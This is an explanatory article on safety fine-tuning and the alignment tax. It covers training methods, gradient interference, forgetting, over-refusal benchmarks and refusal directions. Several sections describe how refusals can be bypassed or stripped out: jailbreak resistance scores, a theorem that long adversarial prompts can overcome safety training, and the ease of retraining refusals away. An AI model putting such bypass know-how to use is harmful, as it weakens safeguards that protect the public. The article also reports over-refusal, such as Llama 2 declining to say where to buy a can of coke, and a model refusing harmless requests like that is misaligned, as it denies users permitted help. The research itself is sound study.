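# Desiderata for safety alignment: changing what a model refuses without changing what it can do or knows

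## What safety fine-tuning is and how it can affect other abilities

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model how to respond to harmful requests, usually by refusing. It comes after the model has learned most of what it can do. Developers want the model to refuse to help with a poisoning but still write code, translate and help with chemistry homework as well as it did before. Many researchers therefore require the training to change what the model refuses without changing its abilities or knowledge. This is hard because refusals, abilities and knowledge all depend on the same numbers inside the model, so training for one can shift the others.

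### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt that asks for France's capital. Instead of answering, a base model might add a similar question about Germany. It also has no settled way of treating harmful requests, and will tend to complete a dangerous recipe if given the first half.

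Developers mainly use three methods to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and each needs a different kind of training example. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get through my neighbour's front door while she's on holiday?"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Each safety example pairs a request with a complete reply, such as "I can't help with getting into someone else's home. If she asked you to look in, she can arrange a key." Training raises the probability of each token in that reply.

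Preference optimisation needs two replies to the same request and a label showing which is better. Here the better one is the refusal above, and the worse one explains how to slip the latch. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. For a reply $y$ to a request $x$, let $s(y)$ be how far training has shifted the reply's log-probability:

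$$s(y) = \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model. DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(\text{better reply}) - s(\text{worse reply})\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how closely the model should stay to the reference. The loss falls as the refusal gains ground on the latch instructions. Only the gap between the two counts, so the loss leaves open where the probability taken from the rejected reply ends up.

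In reinforcement learning (RL), the item contains only the request and a way of scoring replies. The model writes several replies, a grader gives each one a score (for example, 1 if it declines and 0 if it explains how to get in), and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. A careful developer would add a matching item, "I've locked myself out of my own house, how do I get in?", with the scores reversed.

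Fine-tuning has grown in scale. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the grader and 31,000 for RL (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs before a short RL stage. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some developers train separate specialist models and merge them at the end. Refusals don't need their own stage. Developers now more often mix them in with ordinary SFT examples, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

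### Why a few thousand refusals can move other answers

The model computes every reply, whether about burglary or hurricanes, from the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. No weights are reserved for refusals. For each batch of training items, the software calculates a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and a gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves all the weights a small step against the gradient. If the batch contains only refusals, they alone determine that step, but it also changes the weights that produce every other reply.

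Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a standard approximation for the effect on other tasks. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the loss on some general task. A safety step of size $\eta$ then changes the general task's loss by about

$$-\eta \, \langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

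The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. For example, suppose a model has just two weights, the safety gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.1. The weights then move by −0.2 and −0.1.

- If the gradient for arithmetic is (−1, 1), its loss changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. Arithmetic gets worse.
- If the gradient for translation is (1, −2), its loss changes by −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. Translation stays put.
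- If the gradient for summarising is (1, 0), its loss changes by −0.2. Summarising improves.

The arithmetic case is an example of gradient interference. Arithmetic and burglary can be unrelated as subjects and still interfere if they push the same weights in opposite directions. Projection methods try to produce the translation case deliberately. The approximation holds for small steps, and Sun and colleagues list other reasons why scores may drop, including the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

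Refusals spread in a similar way. When training makes a reply more likely for one prompt, it also makes that reply more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar the prompts' gradients are. Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts. All three also refused more than 20% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal. It helps explain this result that harmful and harmful-sounding prompts had very similar gradients, and that this similarity barely changed during training. Teaching the models to refuse the first kind therefore kept pushing them towards refusing the second.

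Refusals became more likely even on a prompt with no alarming words. For "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the total probability that the smallest model gave to a set of stock refusals reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. This is a single prompt on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and the overall quality of the model's responses held up. But a test of final answers would mostly miss this kind of side effect.

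### Forgetting, and how far a model has moved

Neural networks in general can lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that has been studied since McCloskey and Cohen (1989). Safety training can cause a model to forget other skills, and later training can also weaken the effects of safety training. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can wear away refusals that a model learned earlier, the problem that motivates *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025).

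To study forgetting it helps to have a number for how far a model has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Take the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" and pretend that only two replies exist: an answer (no, the mixture gives off chlorine gas) and a refusal. Before safety training the model answers with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. Afterwards the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. With the new model as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, the divergence is

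$$0.6 \log \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \log \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

with natural logarithms. Two identical models would give 0. Swapping the old and new models gives 0.23, so the order matters. The order used above is especially sensitive to replies that the old model hardly ever gave: had it refused only 1% of the time, the same new model would score 1.18. RL training often includes a penalty of this kind, with the new model first, to keep the model near its starting point. The number carries no judgement about whether the change was a good one. A shift of 0.31 towards refusal would be welcome on the burglary question and a nuisance on the bleach question.

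Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting can be predicted from the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task alone. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. RL left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT reached similar results on the new task only by losing older skills. The divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. They argue that RL learns from replies the model wrote itself, so it can only strengthen replies that were already reasonably probable, while SFT pulls the model towards text from another source, however much that text differs from what the model would write. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to keep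 the divergence as small as possible forgot even less than RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirms the gap between SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also attributes the gap to RL's use of the model's own replies, since removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference in most runs. The fit with KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues report was looser for language models than for the image experiment, so KL divergence is probably best treated as a useful warning sign, not a law. Neither team used refusals as the new task, so applying the result to safety training is an inference. It is plausible because SFT on refusals often means imitating refusals that another model wrote, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

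### Three ways to fail one question

A drop in a test score does not reveal what went wrong. Consider the question "What fraction of a sample of polonium-210 is left after 276 days?" The half-life of polonium-210 is about 138 days, so two half-lives have passed and the right answer is a quarter. A model can miss it in three ways:

- It declines, because polonium-210 is a notorious poison. This is a failure of behaviour: what the model does with a request.
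- It has the right half-life but halves only once, and answers "a half". This is a failure of capability: the skill of working something out.
- It works from a half-life of 276 days, reasons flawlessly, and also answers "a half". This is a failure of knowledge: the stored fact is missing or wrong.

An automatic marker gives all three answers a zero, and the last two look the same. Changing the question can distinguish them. Adding the half-life to the prompt lets the model that lacked the fact answer correctly, but it doesn't help the one that can't do the calculation. The model that declined may still have both the fact and the skill.

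Sun and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, on a 10,000-item safety dataset, and its scores fell on three tests of other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, its score fell from 73.5 to 72.0. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about things like length and format, it fell from 64.3 to 57.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 3.3 to 0.8. The SimpleQA drop could mean that the model lost knowledge or only that it declined to answer more often. The small change on MMLU makes a wholesale loss of facts less likely but doesn't rule it out.

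### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

In this research, "alignment tax" now usually means the utility a model loses through alignment training. Utility here is how well the model performs its legitimate tasks, as measured by tests. The term originally had a wider meaning. The earliest use Wiktionary lists is an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the published talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the tax is whatever is lost by insisting on an aligned system over an unaligned one.

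Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured how making a model act like an assistant affects its other abilities. Their intervention was very light. They either placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test question or trained the model to act as if the conversations were there. On Python programming tests, small models did worse with the conversations, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. Models of every size did slightly worse on a word-prediction test. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, and they warned that heavier interventions might reduce other abilities more.

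InstructGPT was a heavier one. After RL, Ouyang and colleagues found that the model had become worse than GPT-3, its base model, at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. This worried them partly because a tax gives people a reason to prefer the unaligned model. Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going during RL, by maximising

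$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first bracket contains the grader's score $r$ and a KL penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, so each update balances learning the new task against retaining the old one. With this term, performance on HellaSwag rose above GPT-3's level, while performance on DROP, SQuAD and translation partly recovered but stayed below it. Increasing the KL penalty instead worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD, and measuring drift from GPT-3 rather than the SFT model gave similar results.

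Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT and left refusals for later work, so its alignment tax did not come from learning to refuse. In most cases, the models would follow a user's instruction even when doing so could lead to harm.

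## The two requirements and the test proposed for them

*Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) sets out two requirements for training that makes a model safe. It starts from an imagined model that is extremely helpful, even to malicious users. This is close to what researchers now call a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Ideally, safety training would make the model harmless and unbiased, and would leave it as useful as before. Training can reduce a model's usefulness, as when InstructGPT lost some abilities through training for helpfulness. In the paper, "harmless" means that the model resists harmful requests, and "unbiased" means that it shows no preference for one group or category of people over another.

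### What should change and what should stay

Bhardwaj and Poria call one requirement "optimal behaviour alteration". Training should make the model harmless and unbiased while keeping it competent. The change should also be hard to get around, so that no feasible method can make the model act as a malicious agent without altering its intrinsic behaviour. They say a model has weak guardrails if someone can get it to help with malicious requests while it treats all other requests as before.

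The other requirement is "optimal knowledge alteration". The method should identify which knowledge to override, delete and preserve, and leave most of what the model knows unchanged. A developer might want to override a false belief about first aid, delete the production details of a nerve agent and preserve the rest of chemistry. Bhardwaj and Poria offer no procedure for deciding which facts belong in which group.

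Knowledge here means the facts and conceptual understanding that a system acquired before safety training. Factual knowledge consists of specific pieces of information, often objective and verifiable. Conceptual knowledge is an understanding of concepts, principles and the relationships between ideas. In the polonium question, the half-life of 138 days is factual knowledge, and the principle that half of the remaining material decays in each half-life is conceptual knowledge.

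Their definition of behaviour is less helpful. They describe it as knowing how to perform a specific action or task and associate it with practical skills, which is closer to capability. The two need separate names because a model that can still write code but now declines to write malware has kept its skills and changed exactly as the behaviour requirement demands.

Bhardwaj and Poria also consider a simpler goal, removing all information that could lead to harmful or biased actions. They judge this ambitious and likely to reduce the model's utility. To illustrate the problem, they compare the question "How is aspirin manufactured?" with one asking how to make methamphetamine from readily available chemicals. Explaining how aspirin is made takes some knowledge of drug chemistry, and that knowledge may also allow a model to explain how to make methamphetamine. Removing the second ability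 may require changing what the model knows about drugs in general, which may make its answer about aspirin worse.

This argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it. Its strength depends on how much knowledge the two answers share. Both rely on general principles of organic chemistry, but the specific steps of a synthesis are useful only for that synthesis, and a method that could delete only those steps would avoid the problem. So far the problem has persisted. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes it as a problem of dual-use knowledge, which is valuable for legitimate science but dangerous if misused. It reports that refusal training leads models to refuse harmless questions as well, while unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from the weights, reduces the model's utility.

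### Utility before and after

Nobody can read a list of facts off a model's weights, so Bhardwaj and Poria suggest checking knowledge indirectly, by measuring the model's utility before and after safety training. As long as the desired aspects of utility "do not vary much", they say, one can assume that the method preserved the knowledge the model needs for its intended uses. For a general-purpose model, they suggest testing question answering, problem-solving and instruction following. Attacking the safeguards can't replace these tests, because an attack measures how strong the safeguards are, not how much knowledge the training altered.

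They did not run this comparison on safety training, which was outside the scope of their paper. Instead, they point to the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, which refused to say where to buy a can of coke. The example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which includes 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them.

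This is weak evidence about knowledge, because Llama 2 presumably still knew that shops sell soft drinks and failed only in its behaviour. Besides training, the model's system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before every conversation, contributed to the refusals. When Röttger and colleagues tested the model without it, full refusals fell to 14%, although the weights were the same. Anyone comparing a model before and after training has to keep the system prompt fixed, or they will attribute its effects to the training.

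Sun and colleagues later wrote the before-and-after comparison as a formula for the alignment tax:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}(D) = U_{\text{before}}(D) - U_{\text{after}}(D)$$

In this simplified notation, $D$ is a set of test questions, and $U_{\text{before}}$ and $U_{\text{after}}$ are the scores on it before and after safety training. The tax is positive if the score fell and negative if it rose.

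The result depends heavily on the choice of test. The drops that Sun and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct amount to a tax of 1.5 points on MMLU and 7.0 on IFEval. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score was 34.2 both times, so the tax was zero. The average tax is 2.8 points, but the individual results range from 0 to 7.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the GPQA score rose from 22.9 to 24.6, a tax of −1.7.

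The tax also depends on which model supplies the earlier score. Sun and colleagues define the tax using the pretrained model's score, but their experiments start from a model that already follows instructions. Suppose that a base model scores 30 on a test of following instructions, instruction training raises this to 65, and safety training lowers it to 58. The tax is −28 when measured from the base model, which looks like a large gain, but 7 when measured from the instruction-trained model. Only the second figure isolates the effect of safety training, so their experimental choice is better than their definition. The helpful-only model that Bhardwaj and Poria imagine would be an even cleaner starting point, because it would not have already learned to refuse in earlier training.

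### Four conditions

A single utility score lumps together requests that call for different treatment. Bhardwaj and Poria do not sort requests by type, but their requirements are easier to check as three conditions on requests and one on stored knowledge:

- **Harmful requests:** the model gives no harmful help, and no feasible method gets it to do so.
- **Harmless requests:** it answers as well as it did before safety training.
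- **Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:** it answers these as well as before, too.
- **Stored knowledge:** it still holds what it held before, apart from anything the developer meant to override or delete.

The conditions on harmless requests amount to a limit on the tax, with a separate margin $m$ for each set:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}(\text{harmless}) \le m_1 \qquad \Delta_{\text{tax}}(\text{harmless but similar}) \le m_2$$

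Harmless requests that sound dangerous need their own limit because an average over all harmless requests can hide how often a model refuses them. If one harmless request in a hundred sounds dangerous, refusing all such requests lowers the share of harmless requests the model answers by only one percentage point, though the people refused may all be toxicologists, nurses and crime novelists.

Researchers write such requests in several ways. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to their safe prompts to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running program) has a partner about killing a person. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of requests about the same topic, so the topic doesn't indicate which one to refuse. The model should answer the request for facts, description, history or explanation and refuse the one for something like propaganda,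 incitement or targeted manipulation. 40% of these pairs are meant to be clear cases, and the rest are borderline or mixed.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the three types of request separately, using three sets of harmful prompts, two of harmless prompts that look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and one of plain harmless prompts as a sanity check. Refusal rates on sets like these cover only part of the two conditions on harmless requests, since a model can answer and still answer badly. XSTest, for example, counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate it is.

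Three extreme models show why all four conditions are necessary.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmless but similar | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Untouched helpful-only model | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Refuses every dangerous topic | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |

A model that refuses everything meets the condition on knowledge, because refusing does not require removing any knowledge. A developer could put a program in front of the model that returns the same apology to everyone, and the weights would still contain every fact. The untouched model has an alignment tax of zero because nothing about it has changed. It also meets the knowledge condition, as long as the developer had no knowledge to override or delete.

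Röttger and colleagues note that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless, and that one that complies with every prompt would get a perfect score on their safe prompts. In their tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct without a system prompt came close to complying with everything. It fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones.

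A model can also stop giving harmful help because it has broken down. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, with no safety training. Some of the tasks called for answers of a single letter or word, and afterwards the models often answered questions about dangerous subjects that way too. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of the one-letter replies unsafe. A single letter gives nobody harmful help, so these labels reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. A classifier that looked only for dangerous content might make the opposite error and rate a broken model as safe. Evaluators therefore need to check a model's answers to harmless requests before they rely on its safety score.

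### What an unchanged score leaves open

Bhardwaj and Poria say that utility should not "vary much", that the aligned model should not be "vastly worse" than its parent, and that training should not alter "a significant portion" of the model's knowledge, but they attach no number to any of these limits. One reader could call the drop from 64 to 57 on IFEval a failure and another could accept it because 57 is not vastly worse, and the proposal gives no way to decide between them. A developer needs to fix a margin before seeing the results. The phrase "desired aspects" of utility leaves a similar gap, because someone has to choose the tests and a general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses.

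Even a tax of zero does not show that the model knows the same things as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare answers question by question. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong forgetting ($F$), and the share that go from wrong to right backward transfer ($BT$). When the score is the share of correct answers, questions that the model gets right both times cancel out, and the alignment tax becomes

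$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = F - BT$$

If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have kept the same 700, or it may have lost 50 and gained 50 others. The tax is zero in both cases. Harmon and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Some of the changes will be due to luck. If the questions have four options, Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would attribute about 30 of the 50 lost answers to chance.

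This kind of cancellation can happen in practice. In their comparisons, models showed low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, along with substantial gains in mathematics. In an average over all subjects, the gains would offset losses. The comparisons therefore show a weakness of average scores, but not how much safety training makes a model forget, because none of them isolates safety training.

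A model that starts getting a question wrong has not necessarily lost the knowledge either. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a number where the test expected the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code. An automatic marker may count such an answer as wrong even when its content is right.

A more direct test requires defining what it means for a model to know something. According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), researchers have used the word rather haphazardly. A common test is whether the model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete one wording correctly and another with the same meaning incorrectly, which makes it unclear what the model knows.

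Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition based on ranking. They take a question $q$ and pair each correct answer $a$ with each plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to rate how likely each answer is to be correct. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

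They then average this over different wordings of the question. For example, a question might ask for the half-life of polonium-210, with 138 days as the correct answer and 276 days, 5 days and 22 years as wrong ones. If the model ranks 138 days above two of the three wrong answers, $K_q$ is 2/3.

Ranking the answers can separate knowledge from refusal. Suppose that after safety training the model refuses the polonium question 99% of the time, but 138 days is still the most probable answer within the remaining 1%. An ordinary test would nearly always score the model as wrong, but $K_q$ would still be 1 because it depends on the order of the answers, not on how often the model gives them.

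The choice of scoring function can change the result. Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores that a simple classifier produced from the model's internal computations. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the internal scores indicated 40% more knowledge on average, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The study did not compare models before and after safety training, so the results don't show what such training hides. They do show that a model can hold facts that tests of its answers would miss, so two models with the same test score could hold different facts.

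This definition covers facts that fit a simple pattern, such as a country and its capital. The drug chemistry in the aspirin example is mostly conceptual knowledge, which has no equivalent definition, so researchers have to use problem-solving tests, in which knowledge and capability are hard to tell apart.

The format of a test affects which requirement it checks. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models often chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject but refused the same question when the options were removed. A multiple-choice score is therefore reasonable evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence of what it refuses. A model whose MMLU score stays the same may still have started refusing harmless questions in open conversation.

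### Why the requirements pull against each other

A model that keeps the drug chemistry it needs to explain aspirin may also keep what it needs to explain methamphetamine. Only its refusals then prevent a malicious user from getting that explanation. Removing the knowledge would make bypassing the refusals much less useful, but it might also worsen the answer about aspirin. Safety therefore depends more on refusals when a method preserves more knowledge. Bhardwaj and Poria allow deletion, but only for a developer who can tell which knowledge to delete.

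*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tries to make the difficulty precise. It describes many alignment methods as changing how probable a model's outputs are without making any of them impossible. This is true but proves little by itself, because language models normally give every possible string of text some probability above zero. Even a model trained on no chemistry could produce a chemical recipe by extraordinary luck. How small the probability is and how easily someone can raise it matter more than whether it is zero.

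Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address the second point. They treat a model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved part. A prompt changes the balance between the two. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the ill-behaved part is in charge are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

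where $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ are the probabilities of the prompt under the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts. Safety training makes $\alpha$ smaller. Within this framework, though, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the two parts remain different enough, some sufficiently long prompt can outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which reduces a behaviour without removing it is not safe against hostile prompts.

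Their theorem establishes that such prompts exist, while Bhardwaj and Poria require only that no *feasible* method succeeds. A prompt that nobody can find or has the resources to look for would not violate their requirement. The evidence on feasibility has changed. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. By July 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models withstood every attack that the research organisation FAR.AI tried. This is not a guarantee, but it suggests that developers can make misuse difficult without first removing a model's general usefulness. It also counts against the strongest reading of *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023), which argues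 that the weakness is closely tied to models' ability to learn from instructions in a prompt, and so is hard to fix without severely undermining what they can do.

The requirements also conflict over how closely refusals should be tied to the rest of the model. Bhardwaj and Poria want safeguards that nobody can remove without damaging anything else, which means that refusals should be closely tied to the model's other behaviour. But they also want safety training to leave the model's competence and most of its knowledge alone, which is easiest if refusals are separate. If a small adjustment can add refusals without changing anything else, a small adjustment in the opposite direction can probably remove them. Their paper is mainly about removing safeguards, and when they did this to several open models, average scores on general tests hardly changed. The problem arises mainly with people who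 can retrain a model, and a company can limit who does that only if it keeps the weights private.

Keeping hazardous knowledge in a model may make its refusals more precise. *Mark, Don't Erase* describes a method that trains a model to refuse hazardous questions and, separately, to predict the answers it should withhold. The refusals spread to neighbouring harmless material much less than after ordinary refusal training, and the hazardous answers do not appear in normal use. A plausible explanation is that a model that knows the dangerous answer precisely can distinguish it from similar harmless ones. This would help with aspirin but would also leave the methamphetamine answer in the weights.

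## The view that refusal can be changed on its own

Some researchers think safety training changes only whether a model answers a request, leaving the abilities it learned earlier intact. On this view, a model that refuses to explain how to slip a latch retains what it learned about how latches work. If they are right, a well-designed update could change refusals alone, and most of the alignment tax (the capability lost through safety training) would come from poorly designed training.

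### Evidence that refusing is a thin decision

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is a broader version of this idea. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarizes it as the view that language models get most of their knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mainly affects the style and format of what they write.

Several measurements suggest that safety training changes very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that most of the KL divergence caused by safety training occurs in the first few tokens of a reply. That makes sense if the training mainly teaches the model to open with "I can't help with that", since even a model without safety training would probably continue such an opening as a refusal.

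*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) overwrote the activity of about 20,000 neurons, the small units inside each layer, in an SFT model with values from a version that had gone through DPO. The SFT model then reached more than 90% of the DPO model's safety performance, although these neurons made up only 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. Random sets of neurons of the same size did significantly worse. It also seems possible to restore lost safety. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and extracted a simple component of what alignment had added. After further fine-tuning had damaged the chat model's safety, adding this component reduced its rate of harmful replies to 8%.

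Other researchers study activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers, and adding more of it can push the model towards some behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction can control whether a model refuses, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) builds on this finding. One direction now looks like too few, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Five is still very few compared with the several thousand dimensions of the activations.

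*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, some on safety grounds and others because a request is vague or beyond the model's abilities. They have distinct directions, yet steering along any of them gives the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. This supports the idea of a small shared mechanism. It is also a problem for a developer who wants to increase refusals of harmful requests alone, because steering the mechanism also increases refusals of harmless ones.

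Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers. A model could therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal depends on reasoning. The team trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Some classifiers separated safe answers from unsafe ones, and others separated true answers from false ones in reasoning tasks. The safety classifiers were nearly 100% accurate at every layer, while the reasoning classifiers stayed near chance for the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later ones. The team then switched off 10% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in those 11 layers,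 choosing the heads most predictive for reasoning. The reasoning classifiers' accuracy fell to about chance, while the safety classifiers' accuracy stayed close to 100%.

Hu and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a model that refuses without working out why a request is harmful is easier to fool. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to change refusals alone. But telling safe from unsafe was already the easier task, and an easy task can survive damage that ruins a hard one even if both use the same components. The experiment also damaged reasoning and then checked safety, so it didn't test whether safety training can change refusals without harming reasoning.

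Even if the decision to refuse is simple, training a model to refuse can change its weights in many directions. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals, the effective number of directions was about 40 to 100 in most layers. They suspect that these unnecessary changes cause the damage to reasoning.

### How strongly researchers hold the view

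Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that a small update trained only on refusals can serve as a "safety patch" that hardly interferes with what the model already does. The Tülu 3 team likewise described its safety data as largely independent of its other training data. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) say they prove in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* that their method preserves a model's core abilities while improving safety.

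Xue and Mirzasoleiman restrict their claim to reasoning models and expect it to fail where the ability at risk is simple. Sun and colleagues, the most cautious, treat conflicting gradients as one of several causes of the alignment tax and say their method gives no global guarantee.

### Mixing data, penalising drift and averaging weights

Training on a model's own replies tends to reduce forgetting, and developers have several other ways to protect utility. Sun and colleagues compared four of these on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same 10,000 safety examples for each. StrongReject measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks, prompts written to get round its safeguards. A score of 100 means the model gave no harmful help. The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method, OGPSA.

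| Training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Plain SFT | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| SFT with general data mixed in | 70.4 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| SFT, then weight averaging | 66.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| SFT with projection (OGPSA) | 87.4 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

Mixing in general data means adding ordinary requests with good answers, so that the gradient reflects both goals. With 10,000 general examples added, the model kept little more than half of the safety gain and scored lower on MMLU and IFEval than after plain SFT. This may be because other models wrote the added answers, so training Qwen to imitate them also moved it away from what it would have written.

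The choice of general data affects both safety and general performance. Mou and colleagues combined about 4,000 safety examples with each of three general datasets. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of general performance. OpenOrca, a collection of answers mostly to academic-style tasks, gave the smallest loss and a smaller safety gain. Increasing OpenOrca from 4,000 to 20,000 examples protected general performance better but weakened safety. A developer therefore has to search for the right mixture, and may have to search again whenever new safety data is added.

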